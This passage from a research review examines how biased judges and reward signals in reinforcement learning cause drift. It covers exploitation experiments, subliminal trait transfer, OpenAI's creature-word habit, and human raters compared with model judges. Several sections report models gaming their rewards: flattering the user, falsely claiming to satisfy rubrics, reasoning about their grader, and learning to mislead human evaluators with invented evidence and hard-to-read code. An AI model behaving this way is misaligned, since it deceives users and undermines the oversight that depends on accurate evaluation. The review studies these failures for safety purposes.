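Wang and colleagues use "exploitability" to mean how quickly a feature spreads after the onset. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bonus on VerInstruct. With a bonus of 0.5, the format feature took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, while the lexical feature on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

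The researchers suspected that the format was hard for a small model to write. To test this, they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time for the lexical feature, 98.7% of the time for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. This fits their explanation, though the explanation is based on one slow run.

Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the format spread. This may be partly because GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by dividing its distance from the group's mean score by the group's standard deviation. When most of the score differences in a group come from the bonus, doubling the bonus doubles both quantities, so the advantages stay the same. If so, a natural bias much smaller than 0.5 could also spread quickly when the answers in a group are otherwise similar in quality.

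### Losses that a benchmark can miss

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on each dataset without the bonus, which shows how much the bias lowered performance. IFBench tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check.

| Policy | IFBench, after VerInstruct | Arena-Hard, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench | Arena-Hard, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
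| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Lexical bonus | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Format bonus | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Tone bonus | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |

All six policies that exploited a bonus did worse on their own subject than the policy trained without a bonus. Most of this decline did not show up in Arena-Hard scores. The self-praise policy trained on VerInstruct had the lowest IFBench score but beat the no-bonus policy on Arena-Hard by two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's model judge may favor some of the features the bonuses rewarded.

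On HealthBench, the policies trained with the lexical and tone bonuses scored slightly higher than the starting model, but 3.0 and 4.2 points lower, respectively, than the policy trained without a bonus. Comparing them only with the starting model would have hidden this loss.

Two of the researchers checked the clean score by grading answers from 24 training steps by hand. Their grades differed from it by 0.095 on average. That average could still hide a shared bias if the differences were concentrated in answers with the feature.

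### Naming the bias afterwards

CHERRL also shows that a bias is hard to identify from the answers alone. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation without seeing the clean score or the bonus. The best version put the start of exploitation within the threshold range in four of the six runs and five or six steps too early in the other two. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed exploitation in three runs.

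The agents were less reliable at naming the cause. In the lexical run on HealthBench, the best version identified the right closing phrase but called the problem "length inflation". Another version labeled the tone run "verbosity inflation". A general coding agent, Claude Code with a Haiku model, gave length as the cause in the self-praise run on HealthBench and placed the onset 302 steps too early.

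No bonus in these runs rewarded length. An investigator who saw only the answers could still have concluded that the judge favored long ones, found an audit that supported that conclusion, and counted the match as a successful prediction.

### A preference unrelated to the text

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through training data that shows no sign of it. In earlier experiments, a student model picked up a teacher model's favourite animal by training on number sequences the teacher generated. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's choices could also pass on a trait when the student generated all the text.

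The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote several continuations of each number sequence. The judge was another copy of that model, told in its prompt that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers scored each continuation by how much this prompt raised its probability, then paired the highest-scoring continuation with the lowest. They used DPO to train one policy on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. They trained a control policy on the choices of a judge without a favourite animal.

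The table shows how much each policy's preference for the target animal differed from the control's on 50 versions of a multiple-choice question.

| Target | Normal labels | Reversed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The judge's choices clearly separated the policies for cats and lions but barely did so for pandas. With SFT on the selected continuations, the differences were much smaller for cats (1.2) and lions (2.3) and about the same for pandas (1.4). In the preference-leakage experiments, SFT had the larger effect, but there the judge had also written the text that the student imitated.

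Magistrali and colleagues then repeated the process with the trained policies as students. They write in their abstract that the effect grows over successive rounds, but it grew only with SFT. With DPO, the difference between the two policies shrank for all three animals.

Most judges give a verdict in words and don't output the probability they assign to a text. When the researchers had the judge choose between two continuations in words, the results no longer supported transfer. The policy trained on the cat-loving judge's choices favoured cats more than the control did on 82% of questions, but the policy trained on the reversed choices did so on 100%. In a direct comparison, the policy trained on the reversed choices favoured cats more than the other policy on every question.

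Something other than the judge's preference for cats must have moved both policies, and a comparison with the control alone would have hidden this. When the judge had itself been fine-tuned to prefer the animal, there was some separation in the expected direction for lions and pandas, but not for cats. The 50 questions were also near-duplicates, so agreement among them doesn't show that a second training run would give the same result.

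### Why each run needs a partner

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same kind of transfer in GRPO. Their students, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's model given a preference for one animal, and the reward was the log-probability it assigned to the list. Unlike Magistrali and colleagues, Kim and Choi did not subtract a neutral judge's score, so the animal preference made up only a small part of the reward. Most of the reward favoured lists to which any copy of the model would assign a high probability.

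Training on such a reward can change a student's animal preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. The student learns the required format, for example, and concentrates on its most typical outputs. Kim and Choi therefore paired every run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite. If judge A prefers animal A and judge B prefers animal B, then

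judge's effect = (change under judge A − change under judge B) / 2

where "change" means the change in the student's preference for animal A over animal B. The average of the two changes is the movement the runs share. The table gives averages over eight pairs of Llama students that wrote numbers for judges with a favourite animal in their prompt.

| Animals A and B | Change under judge A | Change under judge B | Shared movement | Judge's effect |
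|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloth, lemur | −0.595 | −0.772 | −0.683 | +0.089 |
| Shrew, cuttlefish | +0.470 | +0.468 | +0.469 | +0.001 |

Students trained with a judge that preferred sloths moved away from sloths, but students trained with the lemur judge moved away from them even more. The sloth judge's preference therefore had the expected effect, though a before-and-after comparison would make it look as if it had backfired. The shrew judge's students moved far toward shrews, but the cuttlefish judge's students did so by the same amount, so the shift is not evidence that the shrew judge's preference had an effect. In half of the valid settings, both students moved in the same direction in all of the first eight pairs.

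### How much reached the student

Kim and Choi tested 48 settings, combining two students, two ways of giving the judge a preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because too few of the student's lists followed the rules. After 80 training steps, 17 of the remaining 46 showed transfer, all in the judge's direction, at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about one in 20 such findings is expected to be false. An 18th missed this cutoff, at 5.6%, but met the researchers' own criterion.

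The shifts were small, averaging 0.035 in those 18 settings. A shift of that size makes the odds of one animal over the other about 7% higher in one student than in its partner. If the partner gave each name a 50% probability, the student would give them about 51.7% and 48.3%.

These probabilities come from fixed sentences in which only the animal's name varies. The students' freely sampled answers often did not change. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings and found a shift toward the judge's favourite in two, each time by less than one percentage point. Neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

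To check where the effect came from, the researchers scored every list with both judges in two of the settings. They trained both students on the average of the two scores, which removes only the judges' disagreement from the reward. The judge's effect fell from +0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from +0.089 to +0.004 in the other, while the students moved about as far overall as before. Two students with the same reward should not differ on average, so the result confirms that the paired measure responds to the judges' disagreement rather than to training in general.

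### Conditions for transfer

Kim and Choi explain the transfer with an approximation for a single GRPO step:

change in preference ≈ learning rate × sum of (advantage × side effect)

A list's side effect is how much the student's preference for the animal rises when training makes that list more probable. The formula resembles the length pressure in *Cliff*, with the side effect in place of the number of tokens. For a judge's preference for an animal to pass to the student, it has to affect the judge's scores, and the lists the judge favours also need the right side effect in that particular student.

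This second condition was usually not met when the judge was a different model. Kim and Choi found no transfer in the 46 settings with a judge from the other model family. They also found none in 16 further tests with judges of 8 billion parameters, half of which came from the student's own family. These judges' scores reflected their favourite animals, but the judges favoured different lists than the student's own model would have.

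The tests with the other family could have missed small effects, because they used eight pairs of runs per setting, whereas every setting with established transfer had at least 16. When the researchers pooled all the settings, though, the effect was clearly larger with the student's own model as the judge.

Even judges built from the same model can differ in whether they pass a bias on to students. Kim and Choi fine-tuned some judges on a different set of comparisons. These judges still preferred the intended animal on new questions, but students trained on their scores did not move toward that animal in any of the three settings tested. An audit that only asked the judges about their preferences would have predicted the same outcome for both kinds of judge.

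The researchers repeated the experiment with judges told to value rude, harsh or persuasive answers, each paired with a judge told to value the opposite or a neutral manner. At the end of training, six of the 12 settings showed transfer, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. The researchers asked the students to describe their own manner and did not measure how rude they were in conversation. The choices implied by the students' probabilities changed by at most about one percentage point.

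These findings apply to a special kind of bias, because whether reinforcing a list of numbers changes a student's preference for sloths depends on the student's internal workings. Reinforcing long answers makes any model's answers longer, so the failure of animal preferences to transfer across model families is no reason to expect that a length bias would fail to transfer too. Both studies also detected transfer mainly through the judge's probabilities, which are closer to the signal in the familiarity explanation for self-preference than to an ordinary rubric rating.

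### Separating shared growth from the judge's effect

The same arithmetic works for a natural bias. In Liu, Harrington and colleagues' medical runs, answers grew by 1,406 characters with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge and by 3,132 with GPT-OSS-120B. The shared growth is the average, 2,269 characters, and the choice of judge adds or subtracts 863.

As in any judge swap, the shared growth may come partly from both judges' preference for length. Kim and Choi avoided this by having the two judges in each pair favour different things.

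An inserted bias could do the same for length. One run could add a small bonus for long answers to an ordinary judge's score, and the other run in the pair could add the same bonus for short ones. Half the difference in length growth between the two runs would show how strongly the policy responds to a length bias of known size. Measuring the variation between runs would require several pairs, but probably fewer than Kim and Choi's 16 or more, because the changes in length seen so far are much larger than a 7% change in the odds of naming an animal.

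## What developers have reported from their own models

Most of the training runs described so far used small models that only researchers saw. Developers' reports cover models with many users, trained on many rewards at once. In the best-documented case, the developer found a strange habit in its finished models and traced it back to a reward.

### Creature words in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their metaphors. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked the investigators to check for both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give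 the starting rates, and it did not find the increases alarming at the time.

Mentions of "goblin" rose more sharply with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that they were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personality options. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

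OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI calls this a "reward signal" and does not say whether it came from a prompted judge, a learned reward model or something else. A model probably produced the scores, because playfulness is hard to capture in a fixed rule, but that is a guess. If it was a reward model fitted to human preferences, the bias toward creatures could have come from people. The case is therefore evidence of drift toward a reward's bias, but not necessarily toward the bias of a language-model judge.

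The 76.2% figure measures how widespread the preference was, not how strong, because a dataset counts the same whether the words raised its average score a little or a lot. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but there must be at least 21 to produce 76.2%. If the words had no systematic effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, the average score would rise in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time, so the preference was probably real.

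It is less clear whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or the jokes and metaphors that are probably more common in answers that mention goblins. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

A habit can also spread when no reward favours it. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes short bursts of random tokens in a model's reasoning. The developers found that these bursts were likely to reinforce themselves, because some of the rewarded reasoning happened to contain them. OpenAI's comparison makes this explanation less likely for the goblins, since a chance association should not have the same direction in most datasets.

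### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same relative proportion with and without those instructions. To illustrate with invented numbers, if mentions doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might also have doubled from 0.03% to 0.06% of other answers. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, although another reward that also favored creature words could have contributed.

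Reusing the model's own text may have spread the habit further. Developers often use answers from reinforcement learning as SFT examples, so a later model can learn a tic by imitation. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. In Li and colleagues' preference-leakage experiments, imitating a model's text had a much larger effect than training on its verdicts.

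OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had outside that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention these creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

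These events do not fully test the diagnosis. The drop in GPT-5.4 came after OpenAI removed a personality from the product, not a reward from training. The rise in GPT-5.5 could have come from the reward, the SFT data or both. OpenAI gives no results for a model trained after it had corrected both the reward and the data.

### Praise for the question and for the answer

Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded self-praise in their laboratory runs, but it has also appeared in training without such a bonus. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on rubric scores for writing and other open-ended tasks. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined answers with unusually high rewards and sorted the recurring tricks into types.

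They then built a filter for two habits: opening with praise for the user's question, and praising the answer itself, for example in a note calling it well structured and comprehensive. In later training stages, an answer with either habit scored zero, whatever its other merits. Huang and colleagues report that training became more stable and could run for longer. Their description of the filter gives no frequencies for the two habits, so it does not show how far the model had drifted. The filter also misses praise of the question that comes after the first sentence.

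Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, prohibited the same two habits when it trained Kimi K2, a model released in July 2025. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, Kimi K2 judged pairs of its own answers against several rubrics. Two rules meant to prevent reward hacking prohibited opening compliments and any sentence explaining why the answer was good. Two developers needed the same rules, which suggests that many judges reward these habits. Both models may also have started out with them, since chatbots commonly flatter their users.

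Moonshot AI added a separate check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes how such claims can become more common during training. A policy trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning increasingly stated that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. The judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded the answers and withdrew credit if the passage offered as evidence was missing, only a heading, or only a request for an answer.

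The original judge often gave full marks to every answer to a prompt. Equal scores cancel out in GRPO, so a length penalty or some other part of the reward determines which way the policy moves. Besides rewarding the wrong answers, a judge that accepts empty claims can therefore stop contributing to training.

### Confident answers and stock phrases

Moonshot AI warned that its rubrics, while removing one bias, could introduce another by favouring confident answers even to questions that have no certain answer. The company said that the rules against commenting on one's own answer also penalised disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and that the rubrics rewarded a single clear choice when a user asked for a recommendation. Kimi K2 might therefore sometimes sound more certain than it should.

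Moonshot AI inferred the direction of the bias from the rubrics, but published no measurement of whether the model's answers became more confident. The model's training can't show much about drift in length either, because the company cut off and penalised answers that exceeded a token budget.

Developers noticed this kind of problem well before rubrics became common. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model chooses the less harmful of two answers according to a written principle. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward. Policies trained for too long could become overly harsh toward people who made harmful requests. They could also add stock reassurances to most replies to such requests, telling users that they were valid and cared for.

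The preference model, which was trained on the judge's labels and then used to train the policy, may also have contributed to both habits by overvaluing phrases that the judge rated highly only in some contexts. The developers responded by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers and by using 16 different principles to label the data.

The developers also limited the judge's probability labels to between 40% and 60%, because a judge that reasoned before choosing tended to be almost certain of its choice. A 98% preference for one answer became 60%. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The limit weakened all the judge's preferences, good or bad, so it worked without anyone having to identify the bias. They assessed most of these changes by reading answers rather than counting phrases.

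### Policies that reason about their grader

OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog in 2026 that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader rewards, without any special prompting. It cites the system cards (documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks) of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and a preview version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms a picture of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

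Such reasoning could change which biases a policy finds, though it is not in itself drift toward a known bias. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, policies first exploited patterns they already produced fairly often. A policy that can guess what a judge likes might try a feature it would almost never have produced by chance, so rarity would offer less protection against exploitation.

### Whether an audit could have found these biases first

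For each of these habits, researchers could have run a simple test on the reward before training.

| Habit | Test before training | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Creature words | Score an answer with and without a creature metaphor | Thinking of creatures |
| Praise for the question or answer | Add a compliment and score the answer again | Little |
| False claims to meet the rubric | Delete the required content but keep the claim | Covering many kinds of claim |
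| Excessive confidence | Compare hedged and unhedged versions of an answer | Deciding how much doubt is right |
| Stock reassurance | Add the phrase to answers where it does not belong | Guessing the phrase before training has produced it |

The creature words would have been the hardest to find before training. OpenAI could have run its comparison then, since it needed only a set of answers and their scores. But when OpenAI did run it, the investigators already knew which words to look for. Without that knowledge, testing 20,000 words at the usual 5% significance threshold would flag about 1,000 of them by chance.

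A broader audit might have given false reassurance, because it would have found that the Nerdy reward favoured playful language, as intended. Counting words at regular intervals during training would have been more practical. It predicts nothing, but it could show that one word is spreading quickly before the model's public release.

Some researchers now look for ways to exploit their rewards before using them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three ways to exploit its own draft reward, including a fluent chain of reasoning that computed nothing. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward against counterexamples, checks that each repair still handles the earlier cases, and keeps the reward fixed during use. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before reinforcement learning starts. These methods should catch empty claims and compliments more easily than a fondness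 for goblins, because a person or model has to think of the counterexample.

An audit can also go out of date. Moonshot AI used tasks with checkable answers to keep updating Kimi K2's judging during training, so an audit of the first version might not have applied to later ones.

### Missing comparisons and selective publication

None of these accounts of deployed models includes a judge swap or a second run without the suspect reward. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a comparison of this kind, in which four runs use the same data, number of steps, random seed and hardware, and differ only in their rewards. One run uses random rewards as a control. The equivalent for the creature words would be to train GPT-5.4 with and without the Nerdy reward. A full repeat would be expensive, but two short runs from the same checkpoint could show whether the words spread only when the reward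 was present.

Developers also decide which cases the public hears about. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, users who ran GPT-5.5 in an agent tool noticed that it kept calling bugs gremlins and goblins. Others found the instruction in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the resulting attention led OpenAI to publish its explanation. OpenAI also published its account of the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy episode after public complaints.

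Developers are more likely to publicly investigate habits that users find funny or annoying. Users are much less likely to notice answers that grow a little longer or more confident with each version, even if the same kind of reward is responsible. The published cases show that such drift can reach products used by millions of people, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

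## Human raters compared with model judges

OpenAI may have trained the reward that produced its models' creature words on human preferences, in which case the bias came from people, not from a model judge. Developers trained models on human ratings for years before they used model judges, so human feedback has its own record of bias and drift. If people and model judges favour the same features, a model's drift toward one of those features is weak evidence about which kind of rater caused it.

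### Length, lists and position

Three studies allow a direct comparison. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers and 13 simulated raters compare short written answers. Each simulated rater was one of three OpenAI models with a different prompt. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) compared people and model judges on spoken dialogue. Soumik showed two people and five model judges the same 30 pairs of answers, which differed only in markdown.

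| Preference | Study | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the longer answer | *AlpacaFarm* | 62% | 64% |
| Chose the answer with a list | *AlpacaFarm* | 69% | 63% |
| Bias toward longer answers | *MTalk-Bench* | +12.9% | +17.3% |
| Bias toward the first answer | *MTalk-Bench* | −1.8% | +4.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Chose the markdown version | Soumik | 57% | 74% to 97% (four of five judges) |

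People shared the judges' preferences on length and formatting, though less strongly in the two newer studies. The match was close in *AlpacaFarm* partly because the researchers tuned the judges' prompts to imitate the crowdworkers' preferences.

*PRIMEAPE* has the broadest recent evidence on length bias. Its annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and 10 of the 12 model judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did.

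Votes on Chatbot Arena show similar tastes among ordinary users. The site's operators adjusted its ranking for length and markdown, partly to find out why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high, and the ranking changed, according to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The site, now called Arena, describes length as the dominant style factor and the effects of markdown as second-order. Most of the judges in Soumik's audit reacted more strongly to markdown than to length. Policies trained on judges might therefore gain more headings and lists than policies trained on people's votes, but the methods of the audit and Arena's analysis differ too much for a firm prediction.

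Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They noticed that recent models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. The models could be drifting toward what voters like, but Arena calls the analysis observational and warns that a positive tone may accompany better answers.

People can have a position bias too. A third volunteer in Soumik's study chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, always with the same confidence, and presumably wasn't reading them. In *PRIMEAPE*, when annotators preferred one answer, they chose the first 58% to 64% of the time on four of the five criteria. That may be position bias, or stronger models' answers may have come first more often.

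### Confidence and errors of fact

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether crowdworkers trust a confident tone. They prompted models to answer either cautiously or assertively. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers and another rated overall quality. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error, as an approximate standard.

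The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and a factual error lowered it much less. A policy trained on such ratings would therefore be penalized less for a wrong guess than for declining to answer.

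They also found preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning on human preferences increases assertiveness. Among answers of similar rated quality, those from Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained this way, were more assertive than those from a Cohere model trained on preference scores by a different method. The two models also differed in size, data and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

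A later study, *Style Over Substance* (2025), compared crowdworkers, experts and model judges on deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. With separate ratings for different qualities instead of a single overall score, the model judges assessed factual accuracy significantly better, but the crowdworkers did not. The model judges may have detected the errors but given them too little weight in the overall score, while the crowdworkers may have missed them.

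### The same training with human and simulated raters

*AlpacaFarm* comes close to a direct swap of human raters for model judges. Dubois, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on 10,000 example answers and had it write two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers who had passed a screening test chose the better answer in each pair. Language models simulating human raters did the same, and the researchers flipped 25% of their verdicts at random to imitate human inconsistency. GPT-4, given a single prompt, produced a third set of verdicts without added noise.

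The researchers fitted a reward model to each set of verdicts and optimized against it with several methods. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the original model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They scored each policy by how often its answers beat those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Each type of rater judged the policies trained on its own verdicts.

With the human verdicts, win rates first rose and then fell as the reward model's score kept rising, a pattern known as over-optimization. The noisy simulated raters produced the same pattern, but the single GPT-4 judge did not.

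A policy might still be able to exploit GPT-4. GPT-4 also evaluated the policies trained on its verdicts, so a policy that had learned to win favorable verdicts with padding would have appeared to improve. The experiment can detect when a reward model misrepresents its rater's preferences, but not when the rater itself misjudges quality. The same limit applies to the human results.

Noise makes a reward model less accurate because it hides part of the rater's preference. If a rater picks the better answer 80% of the time and a quarter of the verdicts are then flipped, the better answer wins only

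0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65%

of comparisons. The margin over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 15, and estimating it equally well in relative terms takes nearly six times as many verdicts. With a fixed 10,000, the reward model picks up more chance patterns, and the policy then learns them.

In a further test with best-of-n sampling, Dubois, Li and colleagues found that the random flips mattered more than the variety of raters. Without flips, win rates kept rising for both the single GPT-4 prompt and the pool of 13. But they chose a 25% flip rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced over-optimization. The simulation therefore shows that noise can cause the decline, but doesn't establish that it did so with human feedback.

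Their measure of inconsistency, the average error of one verdict against the majority of three others, also leaves this open, because the crowdworkers fell between the two pools. The error was 0.26 for the pool without flips, which caused no over-optimization, 0.35 for the crowdworkers, and 0.43 for the pool with flips, which did cause it. For GPT-4 it was 0.10.

People also judged several of the policies trained with PPO, including two trained on model verdicts.

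| Source of the training verdicts | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Simulated raters with 25% flips | 43% |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts improved answers according to human raters, but training on the noisy verdicts did not. The policy trained on human verdicts did best, though it may have had an advantage because its evaluators came from the same pool of crowdworkers who supplied those verdicts. Its five-point lead over the GPT-4 policy is also only about two standard errors.

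### Growth in length with both kinds of rater

The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. The table shows the average length after a reward model selected answers, or after fine-tuning on the selected answers, which *AlpacaFarm* calls expert iteration.

| Method | Human verdicts | Simulated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best of 128 | 680 | 705 |
| Expert iteration, best of 4 | 422 | 407 |
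| Expert iteration, best of 128 | 525 | 528 |

Answers grew longer by nearly the same amount with both kinds of rater. This is expected, since people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64%. But the comparison is a weak test of whether raters' preferences caused the growth, because answers would also grow equally if length came mostly from the method. Comparing two raters with clearly different preferences for length would have been more informative.

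The PPO policies' answers look less alike in length. After 80 steps, they averaged 624 characters with human verdicts and 863 with simulated ones. But the penalty for moving away from the starting model was ten times as strong in the human runs, which could explain the difference.

A preference for long answers probably does not explain the late decline with human feedback either. PPO policies performed best after 40 to 80 steps, and between steps 40 and 200, the answers of the policy trained on human verdicts shrank from 683 characters to 496.

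### Training that made people accept wrong answers

People may overlook errors in a persuasive answer, so a model trained to win their approval could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the first task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO using one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest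 available tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average in a pilot study.

The researchers then recruited 35 people for the first task and 10 computing students for the second, and sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument or ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the answer came from the trained model.

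| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained, people approved more of its answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, evaluators had an error rate of 58.5% after training, which is worse than random guessing. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, so the increase wasn't due to just a few people. Evaluators didn't try less hard either, since when checking programs they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests than before.

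The trained models learned different tricks for each task. When answering questions, they invented or selected evidence that sounded convincing and defended the wrong answer more consistently. When writing programs, they produced code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes evaluators looked for first. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the models had never seen those tests.

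As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison is like swapping the judge, and it suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than PPO.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. The result therefore applies best to raters who can't check an answer properly. It also comes from small, older models, and the effect may differ in size for current ones.

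In Zhou's experiments, the share of wrong answers accepted rose by 9 to 20 percentage points for three model judges that had not supplied the training reward. In Wen and colleagues' study, it rose by 18 to 24 points for human evaluators, who had not supplied the reward either. The tasks differ too much to show whether people or models are easier to fool, but in both cases the policy's tricks worked on raters whose feedback had not been used to train it.

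### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for its source in Anthropic's data on human preferences. The researchers described the answers in each pair with 23 features and used a regression to predict which one people had preferred. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and they also favoured truthful answers. Hosking and colleagues summarise the paper's training results as showing that optimising for preferences can make models more sycophantic at the expense of truthfulness.

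*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, including Chatbot Arena votes, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so much of the apparent preference for flattery in such data may be a preference for correct agreement.

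A small bias in the data can matter if developers give it enough weight. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In a post later republished as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

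*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the new reward based on these ratings weakened the influence of other reward models. The model seemed slightly "off" to some testers, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in trials.

The episode looks like a deployed model exploiting a human bias, but the update also changed GPT-4o's default personality, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change in behavior came from the ratings. Users who click thumbs-up are judging answers addressed to them, whereas crowdworkers and model judges usually assess answers to somebody else. Users may therefore reward flattery more than either group would, but neither *AlpacaFarm* nor *PRIMEAPE* can test for this.

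### Noise and agreement among raters

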